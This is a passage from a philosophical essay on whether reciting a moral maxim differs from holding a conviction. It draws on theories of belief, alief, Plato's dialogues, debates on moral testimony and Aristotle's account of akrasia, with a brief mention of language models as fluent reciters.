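# Reciting moral maxims and holding moral convictions

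## What it means to recite a value and what it means to hold one

People learn moral principles much as they learn other sentences, by hearing and repeating them until they can produce them on demand. Someone who has learned a principle this way can recommend it to others, defend it in an argument, and then act against it. Philosophers have argued since Plato about what such a person lacks, and psychologists have more recently run experiments on the question. Both ask whether holding a principle differs from having only learned it, and whether the difference shows in conduct.

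A man tells his children at breakfast that people should always tell the truth. Later that morning he tells his manager that a report is nearly finished, though he has not started it. At least five explanations fit his behavior.

He may have been insincere at breakfast, saying it because parents say such things and never having thought it true. In that case his conduct matches his opinion, and only his speech conflicts with it.

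A person who recites a principle may never have understood it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) includes an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which a child learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" without really knowing what that means. Stalnaker suggests that the child half believes the sentence at some point before understanding it as an adult would. An adult who recites a rule about honesty can be in the same position if he has no idea whether a true but misleading answer would break it.

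Or he may believe it only weakly, enough to say it but not enough to risk a reprimand. Decision theorists measure confidence by bets. Someone who will pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the restaurant is open believes to degree 0.75 that it is open. It is unclear how to apply this to a moral principle, since nobody settles the bet. According to Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift*, confidence can also be highly sensitive to context, so the father might be sure of the principle at breakfast and much less sure in the manager's office.

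Someone who says that lying is wrong may firmly believe it and still lie because he is afraid, knowing as he speaks that he ought not to. Philosophers call this akrasia, acting against one's own judgement of what is best.

Or another value may have outweighed honesty. He thinks honesty matters, but that keeping the job his children depend on matters more. He then holds a weaker principle than the one he recited, because he doesn't believe he should "always" be honest. Unlike the frightened man, who will regret telling the same lie, he would tell it again and explain why.

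Only evidence from elsewhere in the man's life can show which of these explanations is right, and a few definitions will help describe that evidence. A maxim is a short general statement of how to act, which people can learn and repeat word for word. A conviction is a moral view that a person holds as their own and that has some regular influence on what they notice, feel and do. A reciter is anyone or anything that can state a moral principle correctly, whether or not the principle guides them. The definition includes things as well as people because of language models, computer programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to produce more of it. They state moral principles fluently, and companies now let them act as well as talk, so people ask whether those principles influence what the programs do.

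Assent means accepting a statement as true, as opposed to merely understanding or repeating it. Belief is harder to define. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) describes it as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. Beliefs persist when people aren't thinking about them, so a man who finds plaid ties hideous still believes they are hideous while he thinks about lunch. But regarding something as true can mean that a person would declare it true on reflection, or that they live as though it were true. Usually both hold. When only one does, philosophers disagree about which counts as belief.

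### Belief as a readiness to act

Alexander Bain, a nineteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that belief has no meaning apart from action. He gave the example of a thirsty animal heading for a pool. Neither the glint of the water nor the walk relieves its thirst, yet the animal keeps going with as much energy as if it were already drinking. Bain took that persistence to show that the animal believes the glint and the relief go together. He also argued that no threat could make a man seriously calculate that three times four is six, because every bargain he made would go wrong. But many other propositions never meet a practical test, and people will assent to any number of those, including some that contradict each other. Bain put religion and political theory in this group. A maxim about honesty belongs there too until someone has to act on it, such as when a manager asks about a report.

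Later philosophers turned the idea into a definition, the dispositional account of belief, which says that to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were true. In its simple form, this account has two well-known difficulties. First, people with the same belief act differently when they want different things. Someone who expects rain takes an umbrella only if she minds getting wet. Second, some beliefs hardly affect conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet, so that to an observer he looks like a neighbour who approves.

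The usual fix is to count private responses as well as outward ones. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2002), drawing on Gilbert Ryle, treats feelings and inferences as part of believing, along with behaviour. Ryle's example was a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater tells people so and objects when they deny it, but also skates warily, shudders, imagines accidents and warns others. On this account, the Muscovite's silent disapproval counts towards his belief.

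If belief is a bundle of dispositions, a person can have only some of them. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, argues that in such cases it is not quite right to say either that the person believes or that they don't. His main example, Juliet, is a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet her black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, she is more surprised when one of them makes a good comment than when a white student does, and the bias affects her grading. Another character, Kaipeng, accepts the ancient Stoics' arguments that death is not bad, but still trembles on the battlefield.

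Schwitzgebel compares Juliet to a computer that tends to crash only after a print job. The computer is stable enough for a child who wants to play games on a flight, but not for a friend who has a dissertation to print. Similarly, someone who wants to know which side Juliet will take in a debate can say that she believes in equality, but a black student choosing courses had better assume that she does not. A full answer lists the conditions under which she acts as if she believes in equality and those under which she doesn't.

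Most beliefs do not show this gap between what people say and how they live. When a professor learns that John has replaced Georgia as head of department, many habits change at once, such as whose office to visit and whose tray to leave forms in. Schwitzgebel thinks the beliefs that express a person's values change slowly and with effort, which would explain why the gap is so common in morals and so rare in beliefs about who runs the department. Moore and Botterill (2023) dispute the underlying theory, arguing in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that his additions to the older account do not rescue it.

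### The view that sincere judgement is enough

According to the rival position, intellectualism, sincerely endorsing a claim is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it. Saul Kripke proposed that a normal English speaker who, on reflection, sincerely assents to a sentence believes what it expresses. Jonathan Cohen held that to believe something is to be disposed to feel it true, whether or not one is willing to act accordingly. On this view, Juliet believes in racial equality, and something other than belief explains her grading.

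In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne traces part of intellectualism's appeal to the thought that beliefs are intelligent states, and that only states tied to language and conscious thought are sophisticated enough to qualify. Aaron Zimmerman adds an argument based on how people criticise one another. If a man absent-mindedly carries his rubbish to the corner where the bin used to stand, nobody calls him ignorant or tries to reason him out of an opinion, so his habit does not look like a belief. Schwitzgebel answers that people can judge someone's reasoning and convictions separately. They can praise Juliet for weighing the evidence well, but not for having deep egalitarian convictions.

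David Hunter takes the opposite view, that someone like Juliet believes what she repudiates, much as a smoker can want a cigarette and wish he did not. This fits her daily behaviour but discounts everything she would say and argue when she stops to think. Rowbottom's account of shifting confidence has a different gap, since it leaves open what Juliet believes in general while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race.

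Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, concedes that the facts do not force a choice between accounts of belief, so he argues from consequences. His example is Daniel, a graduate student who says with passion that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as professors. Daniel tips generously, but he also corners a man clearing tables at a diner to tell him that the job is just as valuable as writing philosophy, and he steps aside in corridors for the well dressed. Schwitzgebel argues that if philosophers grant Daniel the belief because he feels sincere, they encourage "noxiously comfortable" opinions of oneself, because people will check what they would say and never look at how they live. He would keep "belief" for the whole pattern and use "judgment" for the sincere endorsement.

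This is in large part a dispute over a word, as he more or less admits. An intellectualist could agree with him on every fact about Daniel and on what Daniel will do tomorrow. For anyone who wants to predict conduct, it matters less who gets the word "belief" than that assent and conviction stay apart, because a person can plainly have the first without much of the second. (Motivational internalists, who think that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motive with it, would deny that assent can ever be completely idle.)

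### Alief

Some lapses seem to leave the belief intact. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2007) starts with the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the rim, about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Visitors who step onto it believe it will hold, or they would stay off. Some still clutch the side and won't go near the middle. Gendler calls the state behind this behavior "alief". It consists of a representation, a feeling and a readiness to move, which are linked by association and which something in the surroundings activates automatically. On the Skywalk, its content is roughly that this is very high up and unsafe, and that one should get off.

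Gendler argues for the new category by elimination. The visitors are not trying to fool anyone. They are not deceiving themselves, since they readily say that the glass is safe. Nor are they gambling on a small risk, since they don't walk off relieved that the floor held. The remaining explanation is forgetting, and Gendler answers it with a story about herself. She had flown to a meeting without her wallet and borrowed cash from a friend. While she was explaining to him that she did not have her wallet, she was rummaging in her bag for it to put the money in. The psychologist Paul Rozin found something similar in the laboratory. His subjects watched sugar go into two bottles and chose which to label as sugar and which as sodium cyanide. Afterwards they were reluctant to eat from the bottle labeled sodium cyanide.

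An alief could explain the father's lie if he blurted it out when he saw his manager frown, but not if he had rehearsed it in the lift.

Gendler's approach would also give Juliet egalitarian beliefs and racist aliefs, but it seems to fit her case less well. Schwitzgebel agrees that the trembling visitor believes the glass is solid, because the mismatch is narrow. Juliet's mismatch is broad and includes her judgements of whether an essay is good or an applicant is clever, so her bias works much like an opinion. Schwitzgebel also doubts that automatic responses are as insensitive to evidence as the theory requires. For example, people who start parking in a new place soon walk the right way out of the office without thinking.

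### The circularity problem

If we define a conviction as a principle that guides action, we cannot use convictions to explain or predict what people do. The definition rules out any observation of a conviction failing to guide action. When a father lies, saying that he lacked a conviction about honesty only means that the principle did not guide him, which does not explain why he lied. Nor could we have used the conviction to predict the lie, since nobody can find out whether he has it until he acts.

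The claim that the father holds the conviction can also become empty if every lapse is excused. A loyal friend might say that he was tired, that the manager is a bully, or that the report hardly mattered. Some excuses are fair. A skater who fails to warn others because the sun has blinded him still believes that the ice is thin. But Schwitzgebel points out that if there is no limit on excuses, any claim about what a person believes is compatible with any conduct. His rough rule is to refuse an excuse when accepting it would make the generalisation useless, though he leaves the exact principles unsettled.

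One way out is to treat the link between belief and action as an empirical question rather than a matter of definition. The philosopher Grace Helton suggests that if beliefs turned out never to guide action in the appropriate way, it might be better to drop action-guidance from the theory of belief than to conclude that people have no beliefs. Psychologists have long studied the link empirically, but according to *Understanding Belief Behavior Correspondence* (2025), earlier psychological theories have not accounted for when a particular belief influences behaviour.

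A dispositional account can also avoid the circle, provided that one part of the pattern helps predict another. A person's record of honesty may be a good basis for predicting that he will tell the truth now, but that prediction doesn't need the word "conviction". The word is useful only if some further sign, which an observer could check beforehand, improves the prediction. Likewise, a definition that mentions what a person notices, feels and does is informative only if someone checks the noticing and the feeling separately from the deed.

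### Candidate marks of a conviction

Ryle's skater suggests some marks of this kind, and the cases of half-belief suggest others:

- explaining the principle, which means saying why lying is wrong and not just that it is;
- applying it to new cases that the maxim's wording does not settle;
- noticing, without a prompt, that a situation falls under it;
- feeling accordingly, for instance uneasy at one's own lie or indignant at someone else's;
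- keeping to it when that costs something;
- keeping to it over time.

An observer can test in conversation whether someone can explain and apply a maxim, before seeing how they act. This makes the tests attractive, but it also weakens them. Juliet argues for equality coherently and forcefully, Kaipeng can recite the Stoic arguments and finds them compelling, and a clever hypocrite could match them both. The tests expose the father who never understood his maxim, but they do little to distinguish the other four people from each other.

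People can also fail to notice that a value applies, and none of the five explanations covers this kind of failure. Ben, another of Schwitzgebel's characters, reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. He realises at once that he needs another route, yet he drives towards the bridge the next morning and again the morning after. Ben would pass any quiz about the bridge, but he does not think of the closure when he reaches the turning. Similarly, a father might condemn lying and never register that "nearly finished" was a lie.

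Feelings are harder to produce on demand than arguments, and they often show before a person acts. Schwitzgebel applies the test to himself. He says that he values family over work, but finds that his own rising prestige elates him more than his son's successes at school. Still, a single reaction can be misleading, since visitors to the Skywalk feel afraid even though they certainly believe they are safe.

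Sacrifice and persistence are the marks of conviction closest to conduct, so they carry the greatest risk of circular reasoning. If a man's honesty at some sacrifice today is the evidence for his conviction, that conviction can't then be used to predict the same honesty. The marks work only across occasions, as when what a man gave up in March to keep his word is evidence of what he will tell his manager in June. Persistence matters because dispositions can align briefly, as Ben's perhaps do while he reads the email, and then diverge. Sacrifice helps to separate firm belief from weak belief, but not weak belief from a belief outweighed by another value, since people in both cases give way when they have more to lose. To tell those two apart, somebody has to ask the man for his reasons, and his answer helps only if it is sincere.

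## Plato: right opinions without reasons

Socrates lived in Athens in the fifth century BC and wrote nothing, but Plato, who knew him, wrote many dialogues in which Socrates asks people for their reasons. He questions generals, politicians and paid teachers about virtue, and several of them hold an admirable opinion that they can't defend. Plato thinks such people are right without knowing why. In ordinary life nobody can tell, because a right opinion leads to the same acts as knowledge would. The difference appears when someone questions them, something tempts them, or they face a situation that their upbringing did not cover.

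### A general who can quote Socrates

In the *Laches*, from *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (Lamb's translation, 1924), two fathers consult the generals Laches and Nicias about educating their sons, and Socrates joins them. Nicias warns that anyone who talks with Socrates will end up giving an account of how he lives, whatever subject they began with. Laches says he both loves and hates talk about virtue. He loves it when the speaker's deeds match his words, but when they don't, a good speech pains him more than a bad one. He has never heard Socrates argue, but he accepts his questions because he saw how Socrates acted when they faced danger together in the Athenian defeat at Delium. Judging speakers by their deeds is sensible, though Laches can do it only with people he has watched.

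Socrates then asks him what courage is. Laches answers that a courageous man stays at his post and doesn't run. Socrates mentions the Scythians, who fight while retreating, and the Spartans at Plataea, who fell back until the Persian ranks broke and then turned on them. Laches then defines courage as endurance of the soul, but ends up calling foolish endurance courage after agreeing that it is harmful. Socrates remarks that the two of them are now out of tune themselves, since people would credit them with courage from their actions but not from their words. Laches is annoyed because he feels that he knows what courage is but can't put it into words, which is the opposite of reciting a maxim without conviction.

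Nicias comes closer to being one. He recalls a maxim he has often heard from Socrates, that a man is good where he is wise and bad where he is ignorant. Nicias reasons that if the brave man is good, he must be wise, so courage is the knowledge of what to dread and what to dare, in war or in anything else. Socrates later says that Nicias got this wisdom from Damon, a friend who spent time with Prodicus, a teacher famous for drawing fine distinctions between words.

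Nicias has done more than memorise his definition, though. He can explain it and apply it to new cases, which are two of the marks of a conviction that an observer can check in conversation. When Laches objects that doctors know what to dread in an illness and are no braver for it, Nicias replies that a doctor can tell health from disease but not whether a given patient would be better off dead. Similarly, he says, a seer can foretell a defeat but is no better than anyone else at judging whether it would be worse than a victory. He also says that lions and small children are fearless but not courageous.

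Near the end of the *Laches*, Socrates points out that what people dread lies in the future, but that nobody can know only future goods and evils, just as a doctor's knowledge of health covers past, present and future patients. The knowledge Nicias describes would therefore be knowledge of all good and evil, and whoever had it would have every virtue. Yet he and Socrates had agreed at the start that courage is only one part of virtue. Nicias has no answer, and says he will correct this later with Damon's help.

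Nicias's definition may still be true. Socrates himself argues for nearly the same one in Plato's *Protagoras* (1924). But Nicias can't reconcile it with his other beliefs about virtue without going back to the man he learned it from.

### The road to Larissa

If Nicias is right about courage, it is not obvious why he should need to defend his definition. Plato's *Meno* (1924) addresses this question with the example of two men who could give directions to Larissa, a town in northern Greece. One has travelled there, and the other has not but has a right opinion about the way. Socrates says that the second man will guide people just as well. Meno, a young visitor to Athens, objects that the man with knowledge will always succeed and the man with right opinion only sometimes. Socrates replies that the second man will be right every time as long as his opinion is right.

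Meno then wonders why anyone prizes knowledge more than right opinion. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose works could supposedly move, so their owners had to tie them down. True opinions do nothing but good while they stay, but they soon leave the soul unless a person ties them down by reasoning out the cause. Once tied, they become knowledge and last. Socrates claims to know very little, but he says he does know that right opinion and knowledge differ.

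The passage doesn't explain why people lose right opinions, but disagreement is one possible cause. Suppose a stranger at a crossroads swears that Larissa lies the other way. A guide who has been there ignores him, but a guide who learned the route by heart has only one person's word against another's. If a bridge along the way flooded, the second guide would keep his opinion about the route, but it would no longer be any use.

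Socrates then says that Themistocles and other great Athenian statesmen governed by right opinion, much as soothsayers utter truths they don't understand. His evidence is that they could not make other people become like them. This is weak, because many people who do something well are bad at teaching it. But his claim shows how common he thinks it is to have right opinions without understanding them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the *Meno*, the dialogue closes by suggesting that virtue as people actually practise it depends on true belief, not knowledge.

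Whether reasons hold an opinion in place is partly a factual question, but Plato offers an image rather than evidence. Stubborn people keep their opinions for decades without reasons. A good upbringing might also hold opinions in place, a possibility Plato considers elsewhere.

### Virtue by habit

Plato's *Republic* (Shorey's translation, 1930) ends with the story of Er, a soldier who dies in battle, revives on his funeral pyre and describes what he saw among the dead. Just souls spend a thousand years in heaven and unjust ones a thousand years under the earth. Then they draw lots and choose their next lives from patterns spread out on the ground. The soul with the first lot immediately grabs the greatest tyranny. When he looks at it more slowly, he discovers that he will eat his own children, and he blames fortune, the gods and everything except himself. He had come from heaven, after a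 former life in a well-ordered city where he was virtuous "by habit and not by philosophy".

An observer of that former life could not have told that he lacked anything. When he makes the choice, however, he has no city around him whose customs settle what to do, and he can have more power than any citizen of a well-ordered city could hope for.

DiRado, in *Cephalus, the Myth of Er, and Remaining Virtuous in Unvirtuous Times*, applies the story to living people. He starts with Cephalus, a rich old man in the *Republic*'s opening scene who associates justice with honesty and paying one's debts. Cephalus leaves to attend to a sacrifice when Socrates begins to examine that idea. DiRado argues that people like Cephalus are lucky, because they take their standards from their city and those standards happen to be decent. When the Thirty Tyrants seized power in Athens, they ordered Socrates and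 four other men to bring in Leon of Salamis for execution. Socrates disobeyed. Most citizens obeyed such orders, and DiRado thinks many of them had behaved justly under the old government. In his account, some were afraid, some now had a licence to do what they had always wanted, and some were used to doing what won them praise. He is guessing at their motives, but the general pattern is believable.

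DiRado argues that philosophy can supply reasons that survive a change of government and can make complacent people less sure of themselves. Someone who learns from Socrates only that he doesn't know what justice is may still act less hastily. DiRado admits that this is in tension with the middle of the *Republic*, where Socrates warns that philosophical study can corrupt people outside an ideal city. Questioning might weaken a good habit without replacing it.

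Er's story is Plato's invention, so it is evidence only of what Plato thought, and even there the lack of philosophy is one cause among several. Plato also mentions the soul's greed and haste, and says that the souls from heaven were "unexercised in suffering". In the story, hard experience can also steady a person. Most of the souls from under the earth choose more carefully because they have suffered and seen others suffer, and Plato doesn't say that they have studied anything. Odysseus draws the last lot and, because he remembers his troubles, spends a long time looking for the life of a private citizen who minds his own business, which he eventually finds.

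### What Socratic questioning can find out

Socrates normally insists that people say what they themselves believe. Early in Plato's *Protagoras*, Protagoras, the best known of the sophists, who taught young men for pay, offers to grant that justice is holy if Socrates would like him to. Socrates refuses, saying that he wants to test the two of them and not an "if". He is milder with Laches, who agrees to a point by asking what else one could say. Socrates replies that there is nothing else to say, provided Laches thinks so.

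The rule that people must say what they believe matters because someone who argues for a position he doesn't hold can lose the argument without learning anything about himself. But Socrates can't enforce the rule, and he sometimes relaxes it. Protagoras says he would be ashamed to claim that a man can act both unjustly and sensibly, though many people think so, and Socrates lets him answer on their behalf. By the end of the conversation, Protagoras nods reluctantly, then falls silent, and finally gives merely verbal assent "to oblige you".

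Even if the person answers sincerely, Socrates can show him only that several of his beliefs can't all be true, not which one to give up. Nicias, for example, could have kept his definition of courage and dropped the idea that courage is only a part of virtue. Someone whose opinions were all false but consistent with each other would pass Socrates' questioning.

Failing Socratic questioning does not show that a person lacks conviction. Laches fails it, yet nobody in the dialogue doubts his courage. Passing does not prove conviction either, because a practised debater can defend principles he never follows. Questioning works best for finding out whether a person has reasons, and connecting having reasons with doing the right thing takes a further argument.

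### Socrates' denial that people act against knowledge

Socrates makes that argument in the *Protagoras*. He says most people think of knowledge as a slave that anger, pleasure, pain, love or fear can drag about. They believe a man often knows what is best but does something else because pleasure overcomes him. Socrates thinks this never happens and tries to show that their description makes no sense.

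He begins by asking what makes some pleasures bad. Most people would say that drinking too much is bad because it leads to illness and poverty, which are painful. They call surgery and military training good, although both hurt, because the resulting health and safety bring pleasure or relief from pain. So their only standard of good and bad is pleasure and pain over the long run.

If pleasure is the good, then "good" can replace "pleasure" in the explanation that people knowingly do what is bad because pleasure overcomes them. Those who give this explanation then have to say that a man does what he knows is bad because the good overcomes him, which is ridiculous. At most, they can mean that he accepts a larger evil in exchange for a smaller good. He would not do that if he saw both sizes correctly, so he must have misjudged them. Socrates compares this to eyesight, since things look bigger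 when they are near. Suppose an evening's drinking gives 3 units of pleasure and causes 5 units of pain the next day. At the table, the pleasure is close and looks like 6 units, so the drinker chooses it. He needs an art of measurement that corrects for distance. Socrates concludes that what people call being overcome by pleasure is really ignorance.

He then adds that nobody who has "knowledge or thought" of a better available course will take the worse one. This rules out acting against an opinion as well as against knowledge. The father who praises honesty at breakfast and lies to his manager must therefore believe, as he lies, that lying is better, so he has lost the right opinion he held at breakfast. This fits the *Meno* well, because on that account only a person who can measure has an opinion that nearness won't change.

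The argument depends on assumptions that one can deny. It measures every good and evil on a single scale of pleasure and pain. Protagoras hesitates when Socrates first suggests this, and says it would be safer to hold that some pleasures are not good. If honesty and a quiet morning can't be measured on the same scale, Socrates can't swap "good" for "pleasure". He also assumes that pleasure affects people only by entering their calculations. But a craving might move a man without his counting it as a reason to act, much as fear moves visitors on a glass walkway even though they know it will hold. The people Socrates is arguing against meant this kind of influence when they said "overcome".

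The theory also risks circularity, because if every lapse proves that the person didn't know, no lapse can count against it. The comparison with eyesight suggests a way to test the theory. One can ask a man to weigh the same lie a week ahead, in the moment and a week later, and see whether his estimate changes. In many cases it surely does. The theory has more difficulty when a person says during the act that it is wrong, because Socrates then has to reply that he is mistaken about his own opinion. Aristotle would answer that knowledge can be present but inactive, as it is in someone asleep or drunk.

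### Moral understanding

The philosopher Alison Hills has defended a modern view similar to Plato's, first in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In *Moral Testimony* (2013), a survey of the debate, she describes someone who asks a friend whether it is permissible to eat meat and adopts the friend's answer without hearing any reasons. Philosophers call this trusting pure moral testimony. Many of them find it odd, although nobody minds if the same person takes the friend's word on whether animals can suffer.

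Hills does not deny that the friend can pass on moral knowledge. She argues that the listener still lacks moral understanding, which is a set of abilities. Take the claim that it was wrong to tell the manager that the report was nearly finished, and the reason that this led him to plan around a falsehood. On her account a person understands why the claim is true if they accept it, accept that this is the reason, and in suitable circumstances can do six things:

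- follow another person's explanation of why the claim is true;
- explain it in their own words;
- reach the moral conclusion, or at least see that it is probable, from the reason alone;
- reach a similar conclusion from a similar reason in a different case;
- supply the right reason when they have only the conclusion;
- supply the right reason for a similar conclusion in a different case.

The two abilities that concern different cases are the most useful for telling understanding from recitation. A reciter can memorise a reason as easily as a maxim, and Nicias might have learned a better speech from Damon, but it is much harder to memorise answers to cases that nobody has thought of yet. For the same reason, researchers have tried teaching language models the reasons behind their rules. Hills compares understanding to knowing how to swim, which people learn by practice and can't acquire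 just by being told about it.

She values reasons mainly for helping a person extend an opinion to new cases, whereas Plato valued them mainly for helping a person keep it. Someone could have either benefit without the other. A brilliant student, for example, might handle every new case and still change his mind each term.

Hills also thinks that understanding affects an act's moral worth, which depends on doing the right thing for the right reasons. Kant contrasted a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one who does it because honesty is good for business. Hills adds a shopkeeper who means well but gives correct change only because someone told him it was right. He acts rightly, but in her view his act lacks moral worth because he doesn't do it for the reasons that make it right.

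### Taking someone's word

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, argues that there is nothing wrong with relying on others for moral advice. Critics often use strange examples. In one, Sam sees a child drowning, worries about his expensive suit, and phones a friend to ask whether he should save her. Sliwa agrees that this is disturbing, but says the problem is that Sam needs to ask. In other examples, the question is so controversial that no friend could count as a reliable source, or the person seems to want someone else to take responsibility.

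Everyday moral advice looks different. A couple planning their wedding ask a friend whose judgement they trust whether it is fair to ask the richer parents to pay more. A journalist about to leave for a dangerous region asks such a friend whether dodging her family's questions would amount to lying. They have good grounds to ask. The couple would save money if the answer were yes, so they have reason to distrust their own view. Some people are also better than others at recognising unfairness or a lie, as an experienced doctor is better at reading an X-ray, and someone who relies on them for a while may pick up the skill.

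*testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post, argues against Hills that someone who doesn't know an act is wrong has no understanding of why it is wrong, so accepting a reliable friend's word can't reduce their understanding, and they can still think about it afterwards. Hills accepts part of this, saying that some people should practise judging for themselves while others, who would only get it wrong, had better do as they are told. For her, relying on testimony falls short of an ideal but is not always unacceptable. Sreenivasan (2023) observes that even defenders of moral deference commonly try to explain what seems objectionable about it, so Sliwa's position is bold.

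The philosopher Karen Jones describes Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but is bad at recognising it. He can spot crude cases, and he sometimes understands a subtler one when women he knows explain it, but he can't recognise the next one by himself. Jones thinks he should trust their judgement about such cases. Peter would do badly on Hills's list, yet Jones describes him as committed to the principle, and nothing in the example suggests that he only recites it. If her description makes sense, a person can hold a conviction with little understanding. To apply it well, though, he has to trust the right people. If he trusts the wrong ones, he is in the same danger as the citizens who kept obeying orders under the Thirty.

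In her later *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa disputes the list itself. She defines moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong, and objects that an account based on giving explanations and drawing conclusions leaves out what people learn from their own experience.

### Reasons without action

Robert Howell, another critic whom Hills discusses, grants that testimony can give a person moral knowledge and focuses instead on its effect on character. Someone who learns from a trusted friend that it is right to give a lot of money to the needy may know this but feel no inclination to give. He may not see the needy any differently, and the new belief may not connect with the rest of what he thinks. Howell argues that virtue requires judgement, feeling and action to fit together. Hills replies that people who work out a moral truth for themselves can be just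 as unmoved by it, and that a true belief taken from someone else might be the first step towards caring.

Hills's reply is fair, but it exposes a limit of her account. A person could have all six abilities and never act decently. He could display all of them in a seminar, and none of them involves wanting, feeling or acting. Kant's self-interested shopkeeper may understand perfectly why it is wrong to cheat a customer, yet he would cheat if it were profitable. Hills says that people who act on their understanding act for the right reasons, but she leaves open whether people who have it will act on it.

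A lack of reasons explains why Nicias fails under questioning and why people go wrong when the customs around them change. It explains the father's lie less well, because the lie is neither new nor complicated. If he understands his own maxim, he can explain why honesty matters, and he would recognise the same wrong at once if his daughter told a teacher that her homework was nearly done. Socrates would say that fear of the manager briefly distorted the father's estimate of what was best. If so, and someone stopped him in the corridor, he would sincerely say that the lie was for the best. If he says instead that it is wrong but he is going to tell it anyway, more reasons are unlikely to help him.

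## Aristotle: the drunk man who recites Empedocles

Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a man's words don't prove he knows what he is doing, even if he says that a lie is wrong while telling it. He starts from Socrates' claim that nobody acts against knowledge. He objects that this contradicts what anyone can observe, since a man who gives in to temptation plainly did not think beforehand that he should. But instead of rejecting the claim outright, Aristotle asks what kind of ignorance could come over someone who knows better. He compares such a person to a drunk man reciting Empedocles, a Sicilian philosopher of the fifth century BC who wrote about nature in verse.

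### Who counts as akratic

Aristotle uses "akrasia" more narrowly than modern philosophers do. He means a lasting character trait, and in the strict sense only people who give way to bodily appetites, such as those for food and sex, have it. People who give way to anger, or to a love of honour or money, are akratic only by resemblance. The judgement they act against must also be correct. Erginel (2016), in *Akrasia and conflict in the Nicomachean Ethics*, gives the example of a man who wrongly thinks fish is bad for his health and can't resist grilled salmon. He is not akratic in the strict sense, and neither is the father who lies because he fears his manager. Still, Aristotle's explanation of akrasia mentions anger as well as appetite, and it seems natural to extend it to fear.

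Suppose a host offers four guests a third helping of cake. The temperate guest doesn't want it. The self-controlled guest wants it and refuses. The akratic guest thinks he should refuse, but takes it and regrets it afterwards. The self-indulgent guest takes it because he thinks people should always enjoy whatever pleasure is at hand. The akratic and self-controlled guests have the same opinion about the cake and the same appetite for it, so nobody could tell them apart by discussing cake with them before dinner.

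One of the puzzles Aristotle collects is that the self-indulgent guest seems easier to reform than the akratic one, because someone might argue him out of his opinion, while the akratic guest has already accepted the argument. Aristotle quotes a proverb about the akratic: "when water chokes, what is one to wash it down with?" He later decides that the akratic is more curable, because he regrets what he did and the self-indulgent man stands by it. But even if regret makes a cure possible, the cure can't just be to repeat an argument the akratic already accepts.

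### Certainty does not separate knowledge from opinion

Some philosophers agreed with Socrates that nothing is stronger than knowledge, but thought that pleasure could defeat an opinion. On their view, the akratic guest has only an opinion that he should refuse. Plato's *Meno* similarly suggests that right opinions run away unless reasons tie them down.

Aristotle has two replies. First, if the guest's conviction were weak, like that of someone who hesitates, people would sympathise when a strong appetite overcame it, but they blame him. Second, many people who have only an opinion don't hesitate, and are as sure of it as others are of what they know. He mentions Heraclitus, an earlier philosopher, presumably because Heraclitus stated his opinions with complete confidence.

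So a person can't tell whether he knows a principle by how sure he feels. Someone who has memorised a creed may well be surer of it than someone who has spent years thinking about it. The father may likewise have been completely certain at breakfast that people should tell the truth. If he was, weak belief doesn't explain his lie, but he still may not have known the principle.

### Having knowledge without using it

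Aristotle begins his own solution by pointing out that "know" is ambiguous. A doctor on holiday knows medicine, although she isn't using it. Acting against one's knowledge is strange only if one is thinking of it at the time. *Aristotle on Actions from Lack of Control* (Müller 2015) illustrates this with Vrinda, who decides not to drink at a party because she has to drive afterwards. She gets caught up in a conversation, absent-mindedly pours herself a glass of wine and drinks it.

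A person can also attend to a general principle and miss the particular fact that brings his own case under it. In Aristotle's example, a man may know that dry food is good for everyone, that he is a man, and that food of a certain kind is dry, but not have in mind that the food in front of him is of that kind. In Müller's version, Vrinda has forgotten that she is driving later, so she drinks a glass of wine while fiercely defending the view that nobody should drink before driving.

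Müller points out that neither version of the story is akrasia, because Vrinda would not have poured the wine if she had remembered the car. An akratic guest who is reminded of his diet says "I know" and goes on eating.

To explain the akratic person, who acts against his own better judgment, Aristotle describes a condition in which someone has knowledge in one sense and lacks it in another, as people do when they are asleep, mad or drunk. A sleeping geometer still knows geometry but can't use it until he wakes. Aristotle says that anger and sexual desire visibly change the body and even drive some people mad, so he concludes that akratic people are in a similar condition. Reminding them doesn't help, because passion has made them unable to use what they know.

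Aristotle argues that the akratic guest's saying he shouldn't be eating the cake doesn't prove that he knows it. People who are drunk or in a similar condition can recite scientific proofs and the verses of Empedocles. Beginners in a science can string its phrases together but do not yet know it, because it "has to become part of themselves, and that takes time". He says we should suppose that akratic people talk the way actors do on stage.

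### The drunk, the beginner and the actor

Aristotle gives these comparisons within a few lines, as if they all made the same point, but the speakers lack different things.

The drunk man learned Empedocles' verses when he was sober, and he must have understood them for the comparison to work. Müller cites a passage in Aristotle's *Physics* about people who wake up or sober up. We don't say that they have come to know things again, because they had the knowledge all along, even though they couldn't use it. The drunk man likewise needs to sleep, not to be taught again, before he can use what he knows.

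Unlike the drunk man, who can recover his knowledge by sleeping, the beginner has yet to acquire it and will need to study. Erginel imagines a first-year student who has heard her professor say that Plato's theory of Forms leads to an infinite regress, and who repeats this without being able to explain why. But a beginner can understand the words she repeats. Müller observes that a student can write out an argument of Kant's in an exam, and understand each claim in it, without seeing how one step follows from another.

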